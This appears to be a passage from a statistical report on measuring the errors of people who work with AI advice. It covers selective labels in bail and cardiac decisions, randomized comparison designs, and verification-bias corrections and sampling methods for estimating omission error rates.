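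Much more is known about wrong rejections. The panel judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts, and 82 alerts were neutral or worse. So in at least 716 − 195 − 82 = 439 cases, or 48% of the 918 sound alerts, the clinician ignored all or part of a sound alert without good reason, although many of these clinicians had followed some of the advice. The panel could see the alerts and may have been biased in their favour.

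The panel's review cannot provide an omission error rate because it included only visits with red alerts. The 2025 ratings come closer because physicians rated visits whatever colour the tool had shown. They found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green. In some of those visits, the tool ran in the background and the clinician could not see it. Even in the other visits, rating the finished note reveals only the errors that remained. To calculate the omission error rate, researchers would also have to count the errors that the tool missed and the clinician later corrected. Penda's system recorded the tool's input at each stage of a visit, so raters could look for these errors in the earlier drafts.

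## Decisions that stop the outcome from being seen

Follow-up works when the decision does not change the facts of the case. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour does not change whether it was there. But some decisions stop anyone from seeing the outcome that would show whether they were right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, and a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic never learns whether the infection would have cleared up without it.

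Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes ("labels") are available only for cases that somebody decided one way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) points out that the problem also affects lending, since a bank sees repayments only from people who got a loan.

### How this differs from an unchecked case

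Under partial verification, the true outcome exists and somebody could find it with further checking. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe medical datasets that record untested patients as free of disease. Some of those patients were ill, and a laboratory test at the time could have shown it. By contrast, no test can show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and releasing him a month later would not settle the question because his circumstances would have changed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise distinguishes an outcome that exists for everyone but stays hidden for some from one that occurs only if the person is accepted.

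The errors hidden in bail decisions also differ from those hidden in cancer screening. In screening, researchers know least about the double negatives, the cases that neither the AI nor the human flagged. In court, the double negatives are defendants for whom the algorithm did not recommend bail and the judge did not impose it. They are released, and later arrests show which of them offended, so omission errors are visible. The hidden cases are the defendants on whom the judge imposed bail. These include every commission error, meaning every harmless defendant for whom the algorithm recommended bail and the judge imposed it.

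### Comparing two error rates without knowing either

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each defendant has two, one if the judge releases him and one if the judge does not. The judge's decision determines which one can be observed.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compare judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. They consider only what would happen if the judge released the person without cash bail. A decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or imposes cash bail on someone who would not have offended.

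Their method requires researchers to choose at random which cases come with advice. Apart from chance differences, both arms then contain the same share of people who would do no harm if released. Judges either release these people or impose bail on them, so in each arm:

share wrongly given bail = share who would do no harm − share released who did no harm

Nobody knows the first term on the right, but it is the same in both arms and disappears when one arm is subtracted from the other:

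wrongly given bail with advice − wrongly given bail without advice = harmless people released without advice − harmless people released with advice

Both terms on the right are visible in court records. (The equation appears in this form in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. One line of the published version has a sign reversed, although the theorem that follows is correct.)

In an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each arm, the algorithm scores every defendant, but only the judges in the second arm see its advice.

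| Algorithm | Judge | Afterwards | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Released | No offence | 140 | 120 |
| Flagged | Released | Offence | 60 | 40 |
| Flagged | Bail | Unknown | 150 | 190 |
| Not flagged | Released | No offence | 420 | 460 |
| Not flagged | Released | Offence | 130 | 120 |
| Not flagged | Bail | Unknown | 100 | 70 |

Judges released 560 harmless people without advice and 580 with it, so the advice reduced wrongful bail by two percentage points. This is true whatever the share of harmless people:

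| Share who would do no harm if released | Wrongly given bail without advice | Wrongly given bail with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (lowest possible) | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| 70% | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| 81% (highest possible) | 25% | 23% | −2 points |

The trial's results imply that between 600 and 810 of every 1,000 people are harmless. Flagged people should be alike in both arms, and so should unflagged people, which lets us combine results from the two arms. At least 140 of the flagged must be harmless, because that many did no harm in the first arm, and at least 460 of the unflagged must be harmless, because that many did no harm in the second. Together they give the lower limit of 600. The upper limit is 810 because 190 people offended in the first arm.

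We can count wrongful releases directly, without such an argument. They fell from 19% to 16%, so the overall error rate fell by five points, although the overall error rate without advice could be anywhere from 23% to 44%.

The same reasoning applies to the two error rates of most interest. Among flagged defendants, judges released 20 fewer harmless people when they had the advice, so commission errors rose by 20 even though wrongful bail fell overall. We can't tell how much the commission error rate rose, because we don't know how many flags were wrong. The rate doubled from 12.5% to 25% if 160 were wrong, but rose only from 44% to 52% if 250 were.

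The omission error rates in the two arms can be compared even though the number of real problems that the algorithm missed is unknown, because that number is the same in both arms. The rate with advice is 120 ÷ 130, or 0.92, times the rate without it. The rate with advice is between 63% and 92%.

### What the method assumes

Random assignment is the first assumption. Without it, one arm might contain more harmless people, and the unknown terms would not cancel. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that researchers could also use the method on data from ordinary practice, but would then have to assume that recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between cases with and without advice.

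The second assumption is that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision being scored. Suppose judges in the invented trial who saw the advice also ordered closer supervision for some of the people they released, and this stopped 20 of them from offending. Without the supervision, the second arm would have had 560 harmless releases and 180 offences. The advice would have left wrongful bail unchanged and reduced wrongful releases by one point. The method would still give improvements of two and three points, because it would count the effect of supervision as better judgment about whom to release.

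The method also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. A judge who sees the algorithm's scores in half of her cases might learn to predict them in the other half, which would make the two arms look more alike than they should.

### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This algorithm uses a defendant's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can impose cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

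The researchers analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Algorithm recommended | Judge chose | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges who did not see the recommendation departed from it in 30.1% of cases, compared with 24.5% for judges who saw it. The advice therefore had some influence, but it did not make judges stricter overall, since they chose a signature bond 705 times in each arm.

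Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrongful releases, unnecessary bail or the two combined, for any of the three kinds of misconduct they counted. They call the estimates relatively precise. But by a rough calculation, a trial of this size gives a 95% confidence interval of about seven percentage points either side of the estimated change in the overall error rate for new crimes. The true effect could therefore still be a benefit or harm that a court would care about.

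*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results, in which decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the advice was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of defendants in the arm with advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm, and the difference was not significant.

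One reason for caution about the error rates is that the advice may have affected more than the bail decision. Griffin and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw it, and that it covered supervision as well as bail. Judges could attach conditions such as monitoring or drug testing to a release, and Ben-Michael and colleagues left these conditions out of their analysis. If judges with the advice supervised released defendants more closely, the second assumption fails. The similar crime rates in the two arms suggest that any such effect was small, but they do not rule one out.

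The scoring also credits a judge with a correct decision for imposing bail on someone who would offend anyway, although the bail achieves nothing. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would prevent misconduct in only about 5% of defendants, and that the other 95% would behave the same way with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the scoring, and some of them had earlier used an alternative that separates people whom bail would stop from offending from those who would offend regardless and those who never would. That is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail.

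### Bounds when the unknowns do not cancel

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the algorithm alone would make better decisions than judges. No arm of the trial tested this, so the missing outcomes do not cancel completely. Instead, they calculated bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data.

For example, in the 943 cases where judges did not see the advice, the judge and the algorithm disagreed 284 times. Only these disagreements affect a comparison of their errors, because the errors they share cancel out. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge imposed bail on someone the algorithm would have released, so the outcome of release is unknown.

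Suppose 58 of the 195 offended and 137 did not. The bounds come from assuming first that all 89 would have been harmless, and then that all 89 would have offended:

| | Algorithm's errors minus the judge's |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary bail | 48 to 137 more |
| Wrongful releases | 58 fewer to 31 more |
| All errors | 10 fewer to 168 more |

In this example, the algorithm imposes more unnecessary bail whatever the 89 people would have done. The comparison of all errors is inconclusive, with a range of 178 errors, or about 19 percentage points. In the trial's other arm, judges saw the advice and imposed bail against the algorithm's recommendation on only 70 of 948 people. Fewer of the relevant outcomes are therefore missing, and the range shrinks to 15 points or less.

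The real results are similar. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judges did, while the difference in wrongful releases was generally not significant. For violent crime, the algorithm's overall error rate was also significantly higher. For any new crime, the judges were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

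The result for violent crime is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems. Only about 5% of defendants committed a violent crime, so nearly all bail is unnecessary by that standard, and the more lenient decision-maker will almost always score better. Releasing everyone would probably have scored better than both the judges and the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a now-old language model, and found that it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges.

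Analysts can get a single number instead of a range if they assume that people the judge did not release would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. Liu and colleagues derive results both with and without this assumption. It is hard to defend for court decisions, because a judge may impose bail in response to something not in the data, such as a threat made at the hearing. A range does not require the assumption and can still support a decision. Liu and colleagues show that an existing algorithm can sometimes be replaced with one that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

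### When the visible cases point the wrong way

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how the visible cases can suggest the opposite of what is true of the hidden ones. Its example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which doctors confirm with an invasive test. Untested patients also either have the condition or don't, but the selection works in the same way because doctors see the answer only for the patients they test.

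Some forms of the disease show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and others often do not. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe pain or a blood result. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and 1,000 with abnormal ones:

| ECG | Have the disease | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
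|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 910 (0.5%) |
| Abnormal | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 315 of 900 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

An AI trained only on tested patients will predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. It will look accurate if researchers evaluate it on tested patients, but it will rank untested patients in the wrong order.

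Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in real data. They trained three models on patients who had the invasive test, to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the problem above a random one without it. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

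The two sets of scores use different outcomes because nobody knows which untested patients had the disease. For those patients, the researchers counted deaths and other major heart problems within 30 days, which can have causes other than the disease. But this difference in outcomes does not seem to be the whole explanation. Models trained on forms of the disease that are visible on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same outcome in untested patients, while a model trained on a form that can leave the ECG normal scored 0.31.

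In a study of human decisions, evaluating an AI only on tested patients can greatly understate how much wrong advice it gives. Retraining the AI only on cases with known outcomes may make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision-maker learns only from people it accepted. These people are all of one type and have the same outcome, so the most extreme model available fits the data best.

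### Asking experts what would have happened

Some researchers use expert opinion in place of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients whom one American hospital treated after cardiac arrest. Many such patients stay in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether he would have woken up.

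This happened to 867 of the patients. Another 562 had organ failure or a second cardiac arrest before anyone could tell whether their brains would recover. That leaves 1,068 patients with a usable outcome, of whom 726 recovered. The share of all 2,497 who would have recovered with continued treatment could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

Researchers have often counted every patient who died after withdrawal of life support as someone who could not have recovered. This makes each of those withdrawals correct by definition. An AI trained on such data also learns when doctors tend to withdraw life support, and its pessimistic predictions may then lead other doctors to do the same.

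Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from an earlier study, in which three to five experts read a summary of each unresolved case. The experts chose one of seven categories for the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive, from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Most of their answers were 1% or lower.

Shen and colleagues then trained models with and without the experts' estimates. For the unresolved patients, a model trained only on known outcomes predicted chances of recovery that differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. A model trained to follow the experts closely differed by five points. Both models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, so the usual test of accuracy would not have revealed the disagreement.

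Following the experts made the model's predictions worse for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.12 to 0.41. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. Shen and colleagues therefore present the two goals as a trade-off and do not name a best model.

The main objection is that expert guesses bring back the errors of an expert panel, and here nobody can ever measure those errors. If the experts put the average chance of recovery among the 867 patients at 2%, their estimate implies that about 17 of the patients who died after withdrawal could have been saved by treatment. If the true chance was 6%, the number would be 52, and nobody could tell from the data which figure was right. The experts may well share the treating doctors' pessimism, since they have also spent their careers watching patients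 die after withdrawal.

Shen and colleagues accept much of this. They treat the estimates as a record of what experts believe rather than as the truth, and note that disagreement may come from real uncertainty about the patient, not carelessness. They also had to choose how to turn the answers into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "above 0 and up to 1%" became 1%, and they set "more likely than not" at 75%.

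Researchers could test the experts on patients whose outcomes are known, without revealing those outcomes to them. Good results would be encouraging but not conclusive, since doctors continued treating these patients partly because the patients looked more likely to recover.

A randomised trial could show, without guesses about unseen outcomes, whether an AI's prognosis improves these decisions. The number of patients who would recover with continued treatment should be the same in both arms. If 20 more patients per 1,000 recovered when doctors saw the AI's prognosis, and the prognosis affected recovery only through the decision to continue treatment, then doctors wrongly withdrew life support from 20 fewer patients per 1,000. The trial still could not show how many wrongful withdrawals remained.

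## Repairing the estimates by sampling and statistics

Researchers who cannot check every case can still estimate both error rates. They can check a small, planned sample of the double negatives to represent the rest, or use whatever checks clinicians happened to make and correct for the missing ones. Planning is safer because researchers then know each case's chance of being checked, instead of having to guess it.

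### Checking a random sample of the double negatives

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for testing algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the records of every patient the algorithm flagged and of a random sample of the others. The design extends to a person and an AI if researchers check every case that either of them flagged and a random sample of the cases that neither flagged.

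Each sampled case is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If researchers check one double negative in ten, every missed problem they find counts as ten:

estimated joint misses = misses found in the sample × (all double negatives ÷ double negatives checked)

omission error rate = estimated joint misses ÷ (estimated joint misses + AI misses the person caught)

In the invented cohort of 10,000 cases, the AI missed 20 problems. The person caught 8 of them, and the other 12 remain undetected among the 8,744 double negatives. A 10% sample of the double negatives, or 874 cases, should contain about 1.2 of those 12 problems.

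| Misses found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated joint misses | Omission error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 | 0% | 0% to 81% |
| 1 | 38% | 10 | 56% | 11% to 87% |
| 2 | 23% | 20 | 71% | 27% to 90% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 30 or more | 79% or more | |

The true rate is 60%. The most likely estimate is close to that, but more than a quarter of samples would make it look as if the person caught everything the AI missed. The estimated number of joint misses is correct on average, but the rate calculated from it averages only 46%, because a sample with no joint misses lowers the rate much more than a sample with unusually many raises it. Tang and colleagues found a much smaller distortion of this kind in their estimates of sensitivity.

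When a sample contains no misses, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. Tang and colleagues instead find the largest number of hidden problems that would still produce a sample with no misses at least 2.5% of the time. In this cohort the number is 34, which gives the upper limit of 81% in the first row.

The same sample is adequate for other purposes, such as estimating joint sensitivity. The AI and the person together found 188 of the 200 problems, so their true joint sensitivity is 94%. Samples with zero, one or two misses would give estimates of 100%, 95% or 90%, respectively.

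### How many checks are enough

Tang and colleagues give formulas for the uncertainty. With *N* double negatives, of which researchers check *m* and find a share *p* to have the problem:

standard error of joint misses = *N* × √[(1 − *m*/*N*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*m* − 1)]

Multiplying the standard error of the estimated number of joint misses by caught ÷ (caught + joint misses)² gives an approximate standard error for the omission error rate. If the sample of 874 contains one miss, the standard error is about 9.5 cases for the number of joint misses and 23 percentage points for the omission error rate.

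Researchers can run the same calculation before they start, using a guess at the number of hidden problems. The table shows what they could expect in the invented cohort if they guessed correctly.

| Double negatives checked | Misses they should find | Expected 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 874 (10%) | 1.2 | 22% to 89% |
| 2,186 (25%) | 3 | 36% to 80% |
| 4,372 (50%) | 6 | 46% to 73% |
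| 6,558 (75%) | 9 | 52% to 68% |

To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, the researchers would have to check about 5,600 of the 8,744. Tang and colleagues suggest taking the initial guess from the algorithm, by adding up the probabilities it gave to the cases it did not flag. This is risky for omission errors, because if the AI gives very low probabilities to the problems it misses, the researchers will expect fewer misses than there are and misjudge how many checks they need.

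These intervals describe only the 10,000 cases in the cohort and would shrink to zero width if researchers checked every case. Most readers want to know how the person will do on future cases, and even a complete check would leave that uncertain, because 12 misses out of 20 is compatible with a long-run miss rate of 39% to 78%. A cohort ten times as large, with 120 misses out of 200, would narrow this range to between 53% and 67%. Checking a 10% sample of the larger cohort's double negatives would turn up about 12 misses and give an interval of 47% to 72% for that cohort's own miss rate. This would take 8,744 checks, plus 12,560 for the flagged cases.

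Tang and colleagues tested the design on the records of breast cancer patients at Duke University's hospitals. Reviewers had read all 3,336 records, so the researchers could draw 500 random samples and compare each estimate with the true value. The algorithm had found 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. Samples of 125 unflagged records mostly gave estimates of that share between 45% and 87%. This was a fairly easy case, because missed recurrences made up about 1.7% of the unflagged records, whereas missed problems make up only 0.14% of the double negatives in the invented cohort.

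### What can spoil a random sample

A random sample remains random only if researchers find out the true answer for nearly every case they select. In one set of simulations, Tang and colleagues made the odds of being checked 1.2 times as high for patients with the condition as for similar patients without it. Even that small difference biased the estimates of sensitivity, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

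The check also has to be acceptable to people who seem healthy, which often rules out biopsies and other invasive tests. For many diseases, researchers will therefore have to either have a panel of experts review a sample of double negatives and accept its mistakes, or rely on follow-up.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

If some double negatives are more likely than others to hide a problem, researchers can check more of those. Tang and colleagues propose starting with a small random pilot sample and sorting the unflagged cases into groups by the algorithm's risk score. Researchers use the pilot to estimate how often misses occur in each group, then divide the remaining checks among the groups to make the estimated total as precise as possible, a method called Neyman allocation. If they expect little gain in precision based on the pilot, they continue with simple random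 sampling.

Suppose that 9 of the 12 missed problems in the invented cohort are among the 874 double negatives with the highest risk scores. The best way to divide 874 checks would be 319 in that group and 555 among the other 7,870 cases. This would lower the standard error of the estimated number of joint misses from 10.4 to 7.4. Each miss found in the high-risk group would count as 2.7 misses, and each found among the others as 14.2.

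Few risk scores are that informative. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the method narrowed confidence intervals by about 4% when the score strongly predicted the misses, and by very little otherwise. It did not consistently help in the breast cancer records. Even if it had been known exactly where the misses were, the best allocation would have narrowed the intervals by only about 10%.

An AI's own score is likely to be a poor guide for finding omission errors, because the AI gave all of these cases low scores. Symptoms, or a different AI's score, might work better. Whatever guide researchers use, they must give every case some chance of selection. If they skip the lowest-risk group, the estimate will omit any misses in that group.

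### Correcting for unequal checks afterwards

Many studies begin after the checks are over, with records of whatever tests clinicians ordered. Begg and Greenes's correction from 1983 deals with a single test, but researchers can apply the same idea within each combination of AI output and human decision:

estimated problems in a group = all cases in the group × (problems found ÷ cases checked)

The table gives an example for the invented cohort, in which clinicians checked most of the cases the person acted on and few of the others.

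| AI | Person | All cases | Checked | Problems found | Each checked case counts as | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Acted | 367 | 300 | 140 | 1.2 | 171 |
| Flagged | Did not act | 793 | 88 | 1 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Silent | Acted | 96 | 60 | 5 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Silent | Did not act | 8,744 | 729 | 1 | 12.0 | 12 |

The error rates follow from the last column and, for commission errors, from the cases left over in each group:

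| | Checked cases only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error rate | 160 ÷ 247 = 65% | 196 ÷ 980 = 20% |
| Wrong rejection rate | 1 ÷ 141 = 1% | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% |
| Omission error rate | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |

All three corrected rates are right only because each group in the example has exactly the expected number of problems. If the 729 checked double negatives had included two problems instead of one, the corrected omission error rate would be 75%. If they had included none, it would be 0%. The commission error rate would stay at 20% in both cases.

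### Using other information about each case

Clinicians rarely choose whom to check based only on the AI's output and the person's decision. If symptoms also affect the choice, researchers can apply the correction separately to people with and without symptoms. In an earlier example, clinicians tested the 87 double negatives with symptoms and found 4 of the 12 missed problems. Suppose they had also tested a random 1,000 of the 8,657 without symptoms and found one problem. That problem would count as about 8.7, bringing the estimated total to 12.7 and the omission error rate to 61%. If they had tested nobody without symptoms, no correction could have estimated how many problems were missed in that group.

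Splitting cases into groups stops working when researchers adjust for age, sex, symptoms and medical history all at once, because many groups will contain hardly any checked cases. Arifin and Yusof describe several ways around this. One is inverse-probability weighting, in which researchers use all the recorded information to estimate each case's chance of being checked, then weight each checked case by the inverse of that chance. This gives the same answers as the table above when the chance depends only on the group. Otherwise the result is only as accurate as the estimated chances. For example, a checked double negative with an estimated chance of 1% counts as 100 cases, but it should count as 50 if the real chance was 2%.

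Researchers can instead estimate each unchecked case's probability of having the problem. "Doubly robust" methods combine this estimate with the weights, and Alonzo explains that they give the right answer in large samples if either the model for the estimate or the model for the weights is correct. Both models can be wrong when clinicians acted on unrecorded information.

Multiple imputation also fills in the unchecked cases. A computer draws a plausible answer for each one, using the patterns among the checked cases, and repeats this to produce many completed datasets. Researchers calculate the error rate in each dataset and average the rates. The spread of these rates shows how much uncertainty the missing answers add.

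Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation for this problem in 2006 and concluded that it was better than the Begg and Greenes correction. According to Alonzo, de Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in that work and compared the methods again. They found that the two methods gave similar results when the reasons for checking were simple. They recommended multiple imputation when the reasons were complicated or unknown, presumably because it can use more information about each case.

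### When being checked depends on the truth

All of these corrections assume that cases with the same recorded information were equally likely to be checked whether or not they had the problem. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a confusing name because the assumption does not require the checks to be random.

Clinical judgment often breaks the assumption, as shown by the data in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the study of needle tests for breast cancer that lost track of 191 patients. Of 771 tumours with a negative needle test, 139 also had a laboratory examination of tissue, which found cancer in 24 (17%). The Begg and Greenes correction applies that 17% to the other 632 tumours, adding 109 cancers that the needle test supposedly missed. This puts the test's sensitivity at 86%, compared with 97% when tissue results and follow-up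 both count.

But 472 of those 632 tumours did have follow-up, and only one turned out to be cancer. A cancer rate of 17% would have meant about 82. Follow-up can miss cancers, but it probably didn't miss 81 of 82. Doctors usually ordered a tissue examination after a negative needle test because a scan or physical examination looked suspicious, so the tumours examined were not typical of the rest. The correction very likely replaced a sensitivity that was somewhat too high with one that was much too low.

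Alonzo describes regression models that seem to test the assumption by estimating whether checking depended on the disease after allowing for everything recorded. Such a test can be trusted only if the rest of the model is correct, which is hard to judge from the data.

It is more honest for researchers to vary the assumption and report how the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. In a method Zhou published in 1993, they specify how much more likely clinicians were to check a case with the problem than a case without it. The table applies this method to the double negatives in the corrected example, of which clinicians checked 729 and found the problem in one.

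| Chance of a check for a double negative with the problem, compared with one without it | Estimated joint misses | Omission error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 24 | 75% |
| The same | 12 | 60% |
| Twice as high | 6 | 43% |
| Four times as high | 3 | 27% |

A reader who thinks clinicians were good at spotting the doubtful cases can use the lower rows. The conclusion that the person missed most of the cases the AI missed holds only if the ratio was below 1.5. Bayesian versions of the method replace the single ratio with a range of plausible ratios, often taken from expert opinion, and produce one overall estimate. A single estimate is convenient, but it may depend more on the experts' opinions than on the data.

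Researchers can also drop the assumption and report the full range of values that the unchecked cases allow, as with the bounds on bail decisions. This range is nearly useless for the omission error rate, which could be anywhere from 11% to more than 99% because 8,015 double negatives are unchecked.

### Too few misses to correct

Even when the assumption holds, a correction can fail if it relies on only a few cases. In the invented scan example from Cronin and Vickers, the corrected sensitivity of 57% depended on five cancers found in 40 biopsies after normal scans. It would have been 77% with two cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

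Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. They set the test's AUROC at 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5, and designed the simulation so that the assumption behind the standard correction was true. They hid the true diagnosis of about 90% of the people, mostly those with low scores, and applied the correction.

| Share of people checked | Which people | Middle 95% of corrected AUROCs | 95% confidence intervals that contained the truth |
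|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.58 to 0.86 | 77% |
| 60% | Mostly high scores | 0.71 to 0.79 | 93% |
| 10% | Spread more evenly | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost no low scores | 0.55 to 0.82 | 67% |

The corrected values averaged close to 0.75, but the value from a single study could be very far from that. With the checks in the first row, a study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100. The last two rows show that the number of missed cases found matters more than the number of checks. Checking 10% of people fairly evenly gave better results than checking 60% while leaving out nearly everyone with a low score.

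The confidence intervals were too narrow because Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data. If the data contain no missed cases, neither will the new samples. Tang and colleagues use an exact bound for a sample with no missed cases, which avoids this problem but is valid only if the sample is random.

Two published studies had this weakness. One tested 435 women for the virus that causes cervical cancer and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The reference standard had found no cases that the test missed, and finding a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The other study corrected the accuracy of a blood test for prostate cancer. Among men under 60, finding one missed cancer in the lowest range of results would have reduced the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.78. Data from a trial that offered biopsies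 regardless of the blood test result suggest that this range contained well over 100 cancers.

The corrected sensitivity was much more stable in a third example, the study of 14,273 heart patients whose SPECT scans had a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Doctors had checked only 97 of the 6,745 patients with normal scans, but 32 of the 97 had heart disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding 25 would have raised the sensitivity only to 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it only to 62%.

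The 65% estimate can be stable and still be wrong. The doctors presumably chose many of the 97 because something else worried them. If the correction did not fully account for those reasons, it assumed too much disease among the other 6,648, and the scan's true sensitivity was higher. An estimate of omission errors can easily be both unstable and biased, because a study may find only one or two joint misses, in patients who are not typical.

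### When the check itself can be wrong

The estimates so far assume that the check is always right. A fallible panel can still inflate the omission error rate, as in the earlier examples, even when cases are sampled at random. If the panel wrongly finds the problem in 1% of the healthy cases in the sample of 874, it will report about ten problems, only about one of them real, and the estimated rate will be about 92% instead of 60%.

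If researchers know how often the panel is wrong, they can subtract its false findings. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list seven methods of this general kind. But for a problem this rare, researchers must know the panel's error rate very precisely. If they assumed it was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would calculate an omission error rate of about 72%, and if they assumed 1.1%, about 28%. Giving the ten apparent misses a more conclusive test would be better. This takes little work and removes most of the false findings, but it cannot find real problems that the panel overlooked.

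Latent class models don't require a trusted standard. Researchers apply several imperfect tests to every case and treat whether the case truly has a problem as a hidden ("latent") class. They then estimate the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Two tests provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so researchers need outside information.

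Like the simplest panel models, this works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. The assumption does more damage when two of the "tests" are an AI and the person it advises, because it rules out the influence that researchers want to measure. If their mistakes were independent, the person would miss real problems equally often whether or not the AI had flagged them, so the omission error rate would equal the wrong rejection rate. In the invented cohort, these rates are 60% and 5%.

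A model that assumes independent mistakes would also fit this cohort badly. The AI misses 10% of the problems and the person misses 10.5%, so independent mistakes would produce about two joint misses instead of 12. They would also produce about 28 joint false alarms instead of 196. Because the two agree so much more often than the model assumes, it would tend to classify many of the wrong flags the person followed as real problems.

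Researchers can add terms for shared mistakes but, as with panels, a good fit does not show that they chose the right terms. A safer plan is to leave both the AI's output and the person's decision out of the model. Three readers who have seen neither could supply the three tests, and researchers could then score the person against the estimated truth. The readers may still make the same mistakes, but the AI will not have caused them.

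Some models handle two reference standards of different quality, such as biopsy for some patients and follow-up for the rest. The needle-test study used a model that treated tissue examination as perfect and assumed that follow-up had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each. Its results partly depend on those assumed figures.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 methods for studies in which some cases have no reference standard. They also found that clinical researchers seldom use these methods, possibly because they are complicated and their inventors work in other fields.

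### What reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can judge a correction, or make one themselves, only if the authors say which cases they checked and how. The main reporting guideline for tests that use AI is STARD-AI, published by Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds or changes 18 items in an older guideline, STARD 2015. Several items in the STARD-AI checklist concern the reference standard. Authors should report:

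- what the reference standard was, and why they chose it
- who labelled the data, with what experience, and whether they did so during care or afterwards
- whether the people applying the standard could see the AI's output
- how the authors handled indeterminate and missing results
- how much time passed between the AI's output and the reference standard, and any treatment in between
- a diagram of how participants moved through the study, and a table of the AI's results against the reference standard

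*The LEADING guideline* sets out reporting standards for expert panels, in which several experts review different kinds of evidence to reach a diagnosis. It argues that neither STARD nor other established guidelines cover everything readers need to know about such panels.

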